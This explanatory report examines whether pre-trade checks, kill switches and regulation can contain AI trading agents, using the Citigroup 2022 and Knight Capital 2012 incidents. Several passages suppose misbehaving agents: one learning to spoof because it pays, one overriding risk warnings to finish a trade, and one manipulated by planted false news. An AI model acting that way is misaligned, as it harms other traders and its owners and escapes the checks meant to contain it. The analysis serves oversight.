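# Whether market safeguards and public software can contain AI trading agents and other autonomous systems

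## The layers of protection and the failures they must contain

Stock exchanges match buyers with sellers by computer, and most market safeguards are also automated. Software checks orders before they reach the market, cancels a trader's orders in an emergency, pauses trading when prices move too far, and searches the records afterwards for misconduct. Public agencies put comparable limits on the software they run. Brokers, exchanges and regulators built most of the market safeguards for human traders and for conventional algorithms, which follow rules that a programmer wrote. An AI trading agent instead uses a learned model, often a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots), to decide which orders to place without a person approving each one.

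The older safeguards still work on such software if they can contain it, which means keeping the harm from a faulty or hostile system within a stated limit even when the system itself cannot be trusted. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argues in the speech *Agents of change* that it is no longer enough for firms to use their models well, and that the financial system as a whole must be able to "observe and contain" what the models do.

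### One order, from the agent to the supervisor

Suppose a customer of Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, types "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to an AI agent. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a product demonstration that uses this instruction. The agent can't trade on the market directly, so it sends a request to the broker's servers. The first safeguard is a separate account. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent can reach only the money the customer has put in that account, and the customer approves each trade unless he or she turns that setting off. While approval is required, the software only proposes trades, so it doesn't yet count as an AI trading agent in the sense above.

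The next layer is the broker's pre-trade checks, which automatically test an order's price, its size and the customer's funds. US and European rules require firms to run these checks. The broker and many exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a trader's open orders and block new ones.

The order may then bypass the exchange. The Information explained in July 2026 that Robinhood charges no commission on stocks and earns money from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends its customers' orders. A trading firm can sell the customer Ford shares it already owns, then buy replacements on an exchange in its own name. An agent's decision can therefore reach the exchange indirectly, through an order that doesn't show a model was involved.

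At the exchange, a program called the matching engine pairs buy orders with sell orders. Rules called circuit breakers pause trading when prices move by more than a set amount. In the US, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule also keeps each stock's trades within a moving price band. After the match, a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade until shares and money change hands, which for US stocks happens one business day later. To protect itself, the clearing house collects collateral from its members in proportion to the risk they carry. The last layer is surveillance, in which exchanges and supervisors search order and trade records for signs of misconduct, usually after the event.

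Each of these layers works with partial information. A broker's checks cover only that broker's customers. An exchange has a record of every order on its own market but may be unable to tell that a hundred of them came from the same model. Supervisors can combine the records, but only after the money has moved.

A limit is also more reliable if it lies outside the model. For wholesale markets, where banks and funds trade with one another, FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry's Financial Markets Standards Board, describes limits on price, order size and position that "sit outside the AI layer" and apply before any model output reaches the market. These limits hold whatever the model produces, whereas a customer's typed instruction to the agent, such as "never put more than a tenth of the money in one share", holds only as long as the model follows it. Mannix (2026), in *Why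 AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, argues that the uncertainty built into generative AI calls for a more adversarial style of risk management; in practice, that means preferring limits outside the model.

### Order books, liquidity and price impact

How much damage an order can do depends on the orders already waiting. An exchange keeps its unfilled buy and sell orders in a list, the order book, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Here is a small invented one:

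| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $51.00 | 1,000 |
| Sell | $50.20 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $50.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $49.98 | 400 |
| Buy | $49.90 | 600 |

An agent now orders 1,000 shares at whatever price is available. The matching engine fills the order from the cheapest offers first: 300 shares at $50.00, 200 at $50.05 and 500 at $50.20. The agent pays $50,110, an average of $50.11 a share. The cheapest remaining offer is $51.00, so the order has raised the price for the next buyer by 2%, an effect traders call price impact. Liquidity is the market's capacity to absorb an order without much price impact. If 10,000 shares had been on offer at $50.00, the same order would not have moved the price.

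A second agent acting on the same signal a moment later pays $51.00 for every share, $890 more in total than the agent before it. If other programs treat a rising price as a reason to buy, each purchase prompts more buying. Liquidity can also vanish, because sellers may cancel their orders at any time and tend to do so when prices jump. Liquidity is also usually thinner at night, which matters for Robinhood's planned "Loops", standing instructions that the company says can run a strategy overnight while the customer sleeps.

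### Malfunction, herding and adversarial behaviour

A malfunction is the failure of a single system. The agent in the example might repeatedly resend an order for 1,000 shares because it failed to register the confirmation, or it might read "$200 of Ford" as 200 shares of Ford.

Herding occurs when many traders act alike, whether by copying one another or by reacting in the same way to the same signal. It can happen even when every program works as designed and no single order looks odd. Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. Roberts imagined agents conferring and moving into or out of an asset together. Neither reported an actual case, but the possibility isn't far-fetched, since the demonstration Roberts saw offered the customer a choice of only three models. Differences in instructions,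 data and customers make agents less likely to act alike, but the size of that effect would have to be measured.

Malfunction and herding are both forms of runaway behaviour, which is harmful automated activity that nobody intends. Adversarial behaviour is activity by a person or a program that seeks gain by exploiting or avoiding a safeguard. The classic example is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. In the book above, a program could post an order to buy 5,000 shares at $49.97, wait for other buyers to raise their bids in response, sell to them, and cancel the order. A model trained to make money can learn to spoof without any human planning it, because spoofing is profitable. Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner, for instance by planting false news where the agent will read it.

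### What separates the machines

A fixed-rule algorithm does only what its code states, so an engineer can read the code before it runs and list the conditions under which it will trade. Nobody can do this for a large learned model. However, a fixed-rule algorithm can fail in situations its programmer didn't foresee.

A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated market, from a numerical reward such as profit. It can find strategies that no one programmed. If the reward omits something, such as harm to other traders, the strategy may not account for it. These systems normally work on numbers and choose from a short list of actions.

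LLM agents can also follow instructions in plain English, read company reports, write code, call outside tools and exchange messages with other agents. *Agentic Trading*, a research survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), divides these agents into four parts: perception (taking in text, numbers and charts), memory, reasoning, and execution, which turns a decision into an order. Market results then feed into the next decision. This wider range of abilities creates more ways to fail, since any text an agent reads can change what it buys. The types of agent also overlap, as some LLM agents learn from rewards too.

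FMSB believes that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, and that the technique matters less than one might think. This seems right for checks at the gateway, because an order for a million shares is too big whether a formula or a chatbot produced it. The argument is weaker for the other failures. Thousands of customers can share one language model and its tendencies, and a system that searches for profit can find gaps in the rules that a fixed formula would never search for.

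### What counts as robust enough

No safeguard is robust in general. It is robust enough against a stated threat if it keeps the harm within a stated bound. Write A for the set of behaviours that the threat allows, H(a) for the harm that follows when the system behaves in way a with the safeguard switched on, and B for the largest harm people will accept. The requirement is then

H(a) ≤ B for every a in A.

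The unit of harm has to be stated too. It might be a customer's loss in dollars or a stock's drawdown, which is the percentage fall from a starting or peak value to the lowest point.

For malfunctions, a weaker version that allows harm to exceed B with some small probability is often enough, because malfunctions are not aimed at gaps in the safeguards. A check that stops 999 out of 1,000 faulty orders is a reasonable defence against accidents, but it protects poorly against a program that can keep trying until an order gets through.

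Suppose the separate account holds $2,000 and the customer can neither borrow against it nor bet on falling prices. The customer can't lose more than $2,000 whatever the model does, so the cap limits the damage from a malfunction even if the model can't be trusted. The cap does very little against herding, because it doesn't limit how much many accounts can trade in total. Fifty-one such accounts buying together would use up every sell order in the table above. If the customer is a manipulator, the cap limits the manipulator's own losses but does little to protect the people on the other side of the trade.

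Other safeguards have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A price band applies no matter who is moving the price, so it helps when many agents trade the same way, but it won't stop an agent that loses its owner's money slowly at ordinary prices. Surveillance may deter a person who fears a fine, but it only helps explain a malfunction afterward. Layering safeguards helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons, and whether they are good enough has to be judged separately for each safeguard and each type of failure.

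### How far deployment has gone

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in late May 2026 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. At first agents could trade only stocks, but soon they could trade options too. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, compared with a customer base of 27.7 million. A Robinhood vice president said that customers mostly treated the accounts as an experiment. Some used them more for research than for trading, and some had agents compete to see which did better.

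On September 29 Robinhood said over 150,000 customers had agentic accounts and announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its app that needs no technical skill. Roberts wrote that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood's announcement described the product as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Two days later PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) still described the launch as upcoming. By the earnings call of October 27 agent trading inside the app was live, though the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, called the features early.

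Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood claimed that agents *use its tools* that often, which can include requesting a price. The figure works out to about 200 uses per customer per day, which looks much more like software checking quotes than buying shares.

Money is a better measure of how much harm these accounts could do. *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a transcript of the October call from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that customers held over $250 million in agentic accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. That is about 0.06%. Using September's customer count, the agentic accounts average some $1,700 per customer. Sums of this size would be hard to notice in the shares of a large company but would be enough to move the price of a thinly traded stock.

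eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents, according to Roberts, but in September only Robinhood offered a version for non-technical users at scale. It is unsettled who pays when an agent goes wrong. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice.

Professional firms appear to be more cautious. FMSB found that AI in wholesale trading mostly supplies inputs, such as price or volume forecasts, to larger systems supervised by human traders, and that generative AI was not understood to be in use for direct trading. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but the speech cites the FMSB review for this, so it is not independent evidence. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also said in April that firms had yet to deploy agentic tools in ways that pose systemic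 risk, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

Some surveys give much higher numbers. One from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, found that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI. The French markets regulator, AMF (2026), found that 90% of the financial-service providers that answered its questionnaire use AI or plan to soon. These figures cover AI for any purpose, so an agent that drafts reports counts the same as one that places orders. But the case for professional caution rests on what firms and officials say, and a trading firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

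The research gives such firms no strong reason to hurry. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies, 80 of which tested an agent whose trades fed into a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of those 80 reported transaction costs. Leaving out these costs can make a strategy that trades often look profitable when it is not.

Working traders are sceptical of AI agents. A-Team Insight reported from an industry gathering in New York that no one is letting an LLM place orders in a live, fast-moving market, because the risk of invented facts and unpredictable behaviour is too high. In November 2026 the traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, said their jobs would last a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Alex Svanevik, the head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang (2026),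 in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Both the traders and Svanevik have an obvious interest in their predictions. The traders' point about relationships has some force when a fund must find a counterparty for a very large block of shares, but it doesn't apply to customers with $1,700 and a phone, who are the ones now using agents.

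## Checks on orders before they reach the market

When one of these customers' agents sends an order, the broker's pre-trade checks test it in a fraction of a second, usually with nobody watching. Each check compares a number from the order or the account with a preset limit and rejects the order if the number is outside that limit. The checks therefore miss any mistake that leaves every number within its limit.

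### What each check compares

A price collar rejects orders priced too far from a recent market price. If a share trades at $50, a 5% collar rejects any offer to buy above $52.50. The percentage has to differ between shares, because a 5% move is rare for some and routine for others.

Brokers also need to cap the size of each order, in both number of shares and total value, since 10,000 shares cost $2,000 at 20 cents each and $5 million at $500. These caps catch big mistakes better than small ones. An agent that reads "$200 of Ford" as 200 shares would place a $10,000 order if the stock traded at $50, and a broker with a cap of $12,000 per order would let it through.

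The credit or capital threshold might still stop the order. This check adds the new order to what the customer already owes or has waiting in the market, and rejects it if the total exceeds the customer's cash or credit. It would reject a $10,000 order from an account with only $2,000 to spend. A position limit also uses a running total, but keeps a separate one for each stock, so it stops an agent that has enough money from putting it all into one small company.

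The remaining checks cover an account's behaviour over time. A message limit caps how often an account can send, change or cancel orders, so an agent stuck in a loop can trip it even if each order is tiny. A duplicate-order test compares each order with those the same account sent moments earlier. It would catch the agent that missed a confirmation and resent its order for 1,000 shares, a small version of the fault that brought down the US trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The test can't be too strict, because ordinary trading algorithms send many identical small orders on purpose. A language model may also change the order slightly when it resends it, for example to 990 shares, and a test for exact copies would miss that.

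People can defeat a check while trying to be helpful. In May 2018 a Citigroup trading desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and got one of them, for 2 million shares at any price, into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The lone purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes the incident. The size limit worked as designed, but splitting the order got under it. A simple price collar would not have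 helped, because the order had no specified price to compare.

### Who has to run the checks, and who picks the numbers

In the US, the duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The adopting release, *risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that also matches orders) and to brokers that give customers such access.

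The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would breach them. They must also reject orders that exceed "appropriate" limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule contains no figures, so each broker sets its own. Each must also review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

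The broker must also keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but none of the financial ones. The control requirement is probably the most useful part of the rule for containing AI agents, because it means that neither the agent, its owner, nor the company that built the model can raise the limits.

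The European counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers call RTS 6, for regulatory technical standard. The UK kept it in its own law when it left the EU. It applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading and is more specific than the American rule. Firms must run price collars, caps on order value and volume, and limits on the number of messages. They must also count how often a strategy has repeated itself, and after a set number of repeats the system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

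RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits before they deploy an algorithm, covering the number of instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it may use. Here too, firms choose the figures themselves. While the algorithm is running, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds. A separate European standard requires exchanges to apply their own price collars and order-size caps, and the Wiener Börse's *pre trade controls* page describes how the Vienna exchange applies them to every order before it enters the order book.

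Firms sometimes want to send an order that their own checks have stopped, perhaps because a client wants to sell an enormous holding. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Many trading systems also have much weaker checks, which the PRA calls soft blocks. These are warnings that a trader can dismiss, whereas an individual trader can't override a hard block. Citigroup's London business had both kinds of block, and an incident one morning in 2022 tested them severely.

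### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The details come mainly from *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets. A client had asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order system and typed 58 million in the quantity box instead of the value box. The system created a basket of 58 million units of an index priced at nearly $7,700 per unit. The basket contained $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended trade.

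The trader checked the total, but the screen field that should have shown it relied on a price feed that was down. The software substituted a price of −1, which, multiplied by 58 million units, gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among the 711, and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning applied to any basket worth over $100 million, but the missing price feed had disabled it too, so it displayed only a message that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A last box showed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

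The orders then went to an algorithm designed to spread sales over the whole day in line with normal trading volume. The FCA's figures show where the basket ended up:

| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The algorithm's system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
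| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA wrote that the sales "coincided" with the fall but did not say that they caused all of it. Citigroup lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, about £61.6 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling.

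The hard blocks did work, removing more than half of the basket's value. They capped orders in a single stock at $2 billion and 200 million shares. But $2 billion was an oddly high cap. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be about 12,000 times too large and still pass.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped every order. A hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, which Citigroup already applied to orders that bypassed its algorithms, would also have stopped them all.

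Among the later controls, the limit on the rate of messages seems to have had the most effect, since the FCA mentions 226 suspensions from it. A control on price moves, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Seven orders were refused on arrival because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, not because of risk limits.

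The damage was small relative to the mistake largely because the algorithm sold slowly. It sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received before the cancellation. If the trader had chosen to sell at once, the same failures could have done far more harm in the same 14 minutes.

The trader noticed at 09:07 that the bank's position looked wrong, and found the error without help from the two teams that were supposed to be watching. The desk that normally monitored these trades was on scheduled leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. They phoned around the bank and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

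The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and it found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. Within two weeks of the accident, the bank had installed the $4 billion basket block, cut the cap per stock to $250 million and returned the price-move control to 5%. These fixes only required changing a few numbers and adding one missing rule, which makes the bank's failure to act on four years of warnings harder to excuse.

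A person made this mistake, but an agent makes a similar one when it reads a dollar amount as a number of shares. An agent could easily read all 711 warnings but might not act on them. If it has been told to complete a trade and can override the warnings, it may do so, and much faster than the trader did. A warning can contain an agent only if someone else has to approve the override, as RTS 6 requires for blocked orders.

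Robinhood's optional approval step is also a soft block, and it may become less effective with use. The law firm Debevoise argued in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that people will find it difficult to review AI recommendations while they are still useful. The Citigroup trader, a professional, clicked "OK" even though the correct total was on the screen.

### How small permitted orders add up

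Suppose now that every limit is sensible and every check works. Let L be the most that one account may buy at once and N the number of accounts. The checks guarantee only that the accounts together buy no more than

N × L.

If 1,000 accounts may each place a $12,000 order, together they can buy $12 million of the same share at once without breaking any limit.

Checks against trading volume don't solve this, because they also apply to one order at a time. If $5 million of a company's shares normally trade each day, one $12,000 order is 0.24% of that volume, far below the 30% at which Citigroup's soft warning appeared. The thousand orders together equal 240% of it.

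Rule 15c3-5 requires a total threshold for the whole broker as well as for each customer. But the firm-wide threshold is meant to limit the broker's own financial exposure, and customers who pay in cash create little of that. It also has to be high enough for the broker's entire business. At a broker of Robinhood's size, an extra $12 million would use up very little of it, even if all the money went into one tiny company.

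A broker could instead cap the amount that all of its agent accounts together may buy of any one share. Both sets of rules allow this. The American rules provide for thresholds "by sector, security, or otherwise" where appropriate, and RTS 6 provides for limits on exposure to particular instruments. Neither requires brokers to group accounts by the AI model behind them.

Such a cap would force the broker to refuse some customers' ordinary orders because other customers ordered first. If it also applied to sales, it could stop people from selling a falling share. A cap on purchases alone seems easier to defend, but it wouldn't limit a rush to sell, which is more frightening. Either cap would also cover only one broker's customers, so if ten brokers each allowed $2 million, customers using the same model could still buy $20 million between them.

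### Whether the rules reach a customer's agent

US rules on order checks mostly cover AI trading agents. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to check orders, whether they come from an AI agent or anyone else. However, the rule concerns trading on exchanges and alternative trading systems, and Robinhood sends many orders to trading firms that can fill them from their own shares. Read literally, the rule may then apply only when the trading firm buys replacement shares on an exchange, and by then a single order can combine the trades of hundreds of customers. A retail broker still has a strong reason to check that its customers have enough funds, since it is likely to bear the loss if they can't pay.

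European rules cover AI agents less clearly. RTS 6 applies to firms engaged in algorithmic trading and to firms that let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the firm's trading code. Firms that give clients this access must pass every client order through checks that only the firm can adjust. Someone whose agent places orders through an ordinary phone app doesn't clearly fall into either category, but the exchange's own price collars and size caps still apply to any order that reaches it.

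The harder legal questions go beyond the size and price of orders. On June 23, 2026, a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents at retail brokers. In the letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), they pointed to disclosures in which brokers disclaim any duty to control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents. They asked whether choosing an outside agent reduces the broker's duties to the customer, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size for accounts that use agents.

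The lawmakers asked the SEC for answers by July 31, but no reply appears to be public. Their letter doesn't mention Rule 15c3-5, which already covers part of the question about order size. The rule requires brokers within its scope to have a limit, but nobody has told them what it should be for an agent.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has published more, though mostly as advice. It considers its rules technology-neutral, so existing duties still apply when a firm uses AI (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). FINRA's December 2025 oversight report was its first to discuss AI agents. In it, FINRA added that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access (summarized in Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA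 described "trade execution agents" that devise strategies and carry out transactions, and invited comments from brokers to inform later guidance.

FINRA's next annual report came out on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the practices that FINRA suggested for agents, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. The last suggestion probably applies to agents that brokers run for their own work, not to customers' agents that trade through the customers' accounts. If it covered both, it would rule out the product that Robinhood has been selling since May. These practices are only suggestions, so a broker that ignores them has not necessarily broken a rule.

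Better Markets (2026), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, makes a good argument that regulators need few new laws. It told the House committee's Democrats in August that existing laws go "a long way, if regulators want to use them". It argued that an adviser who owes a client loyalty and care still owes both after handing the recommendation to a machine. It cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's errors and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

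This argument is strongest when the firm supplies the AI. An agent inside Robinhood's own app looks much like the airline's chatbot. The argument is harder to apply when the customer picks another company's model, writes the instructions and connects it to the account. Better Markets wants the institution that deploys the system to be liable, but here the customer arguably deployed it. The broker can still be responsible for running its order checks badly. It is much less clear that the broker should be liable for a foolish trade that passed those checks, any more than it would be if the customer had got the idea from a newspaper.

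Regulators don't always keep their rules technology-neutral. Better Markets reported that in April 2026 the US banking agencies explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on managing model risk. That guidance is for banks, so it doesn't change a broker's duties.

US banking regulators can examine the outside technology firms that serve banks, but the SEC lacks comparable power over companies that supply AI models, according to Better Markets. If an update to a popular model leads customers at many brokers to start buying the same share, each broker can check its own orders, but the SEC has no clear right to examine the update.

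## Kill switches and who can use them

A kill switch is for cases when something is plainly wrong but an agent's orders keep passing the pre-trade checks. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare such switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in dangerous conditions. The comparison slightly overstates what a market kill switch does, because cancelling a trader's orders doesn't undo the purchases the trader has already made.

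### Four places to cut the connection

Suppose a trading firm's AI agent has bought $5 million of shares. To hedge against a general fall in prices, it has also sold $3 million of index futures, contracts that earn the seller money when the market falls. It has an open order to sell another $2 million. Then it starts sending orders that nobody at the firm wants.

The firm can use its own switch. A trader, a risk manager or an automatic rule triggers it, and the firm's gateway, the program through which its orders leave, then blocks new orders from the agent and cancels its open ones. The European rule RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, on every exchange they use. This switch is the most precise because the firm knows which orders came from the agent and can leave the rest in place. But it also cancels the order for the last $2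 million of futures. The firm still owns $5 million of shares with only $3 million of protection, so a 5% fall in the market would cost it about $100,000, and the software that managed the hedge can no longer trade.

If an agent trades through a broker, the broker can revoke its access without waiting for the customer to agree, and the broker's servers then refuse new orders. The customer can do much the same by withdrawing the agent's login permission. Neither step necessarily cancels orders already waiting at an exchange, so someone may have to cancel them separately. The customer's positions also stay open. If the agent trades futures through a second broker, it can keep selling them there.

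An exchange can also remove all of a member firm's orders from its book with one instruction, called a mass cancel, and block new ones. The firm may ask for this, or the exchange may act on its own authority, for example after suspending the firm. Orders on other exchanges stay open. An exchange that can't tell the agent's orders from the firm's other orders will cancel them all, including any that protect other positions.

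Many exchanges offer an automatic safeguard called cancel on disconnect. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other short "heartbeat" messages, and if these stop, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders, though some exchanges keep orders meant to last longer than a day. The safeguard protects a firm that can no longer see the market or withdraw its old prices. It doesn't stop an agent that is trading wildly, because the agent is still connected.

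After any of these four steps, someone still has to decide what to do with the shares and futures. A firm could program its switch to sell everything automatically, but a forced sale can push prices down further. In simulated markets, halting an agent has proved safer than selling its position.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One morning in 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, flooded the market with orders no customer had placed and took about 45 minutes to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure to code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

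The code was part of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, nothing would stop Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was full.

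In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the exchange's program began on August 1, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg.

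SMARS responded to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

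Knight had warnings before trading opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the firm's outgoing orders, so exceeding it didn't block them. The firm's monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

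Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, so it then relied mainly on its technology staff to find and repair the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers and began to run there too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

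A trading group in another part of Knight's business already used software that automatically stopped certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But when Knight reviewed its safeguards for the Market Access Rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

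Of the four switches, only Knight's own would have helped much. Knight was itself the broker, so no other broker could have stopped its orders. Its computers stayed connected, so cancel on disconnect would not have activated. Each exchange that SMARS used would have had to block Knight separately, and cancelling open orders without blocking new ones would have done very little.

### What a faster halt would have saved

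If the losses had accrued evenly, Knight would have lost $460 million ÷ 45, or about $10.2 million a minute.

| Halt after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10.2m | $449.8m |
| 5 minutes | $51.1m | $408.9m |
| 14 minutes | $143.1m | $316.9m |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460m | none |

The 14-minute row uses the time the Citigroup trader took to cancel the mistaken basket in 2022. Even a halt that slow would have saved Knight more than two-thirds of the money it lost.

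The losses almost certainly didn't build up evenly. The SEC's order doesn't give figures for each minute, but losses per minute were probably smaller early on, because the failed repair made the problem worse partway through and a large position usually costs more per share to sell than a small one. If so, an early halt would have saved even more than the table suggests.

An automatic switch could have acted far sooner. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. If Knight had then lost about 7% of its position, the same share it eventually lost, the loss would have been roughly $140,000. This is a best case, because the account also held positions from other sources and Knight may not have chosen $2 million with a shutdown in mind. A limit that halts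 trading has to be high enough not to interrupt normal business, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped SMARS in under a minute and a half.

### The proposals of 2026

In Britain, discussion has moved on to kill switches that would cover a whole market or a whole AI model, but none of the proposals has become a rule.

In the June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England could explore this and other questions through simulations, which it is experimenting with alongside Germany's central bank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements. This research is a start, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop trading. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain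 AI meltdowns* also noted that in January members of Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

A market-wide kill switch for AI would also need a way to identify AI orders. Unless firms reliably labelled the orders their models produced, the switch would have to stop everyone's trading, and it would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary trading halt.

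On September 30 Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, published an article that Popowicz (2026) summed up in the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The passages quoted elsewhere are more general. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Bailey worried that the most advanced models were improving themselves in a "closed loop". He wanted rigorous testing before and after deployment to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective", and thought that formal regulation was the wrong place to start. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (City AM, 2026) reported that he also wanted an agreed way for regulators to test self-improving models and intervene in them. The article is Bailey's opinion and isn't binding, and it concerns advanced AI in general, whereas Breeden was talking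 about trading.

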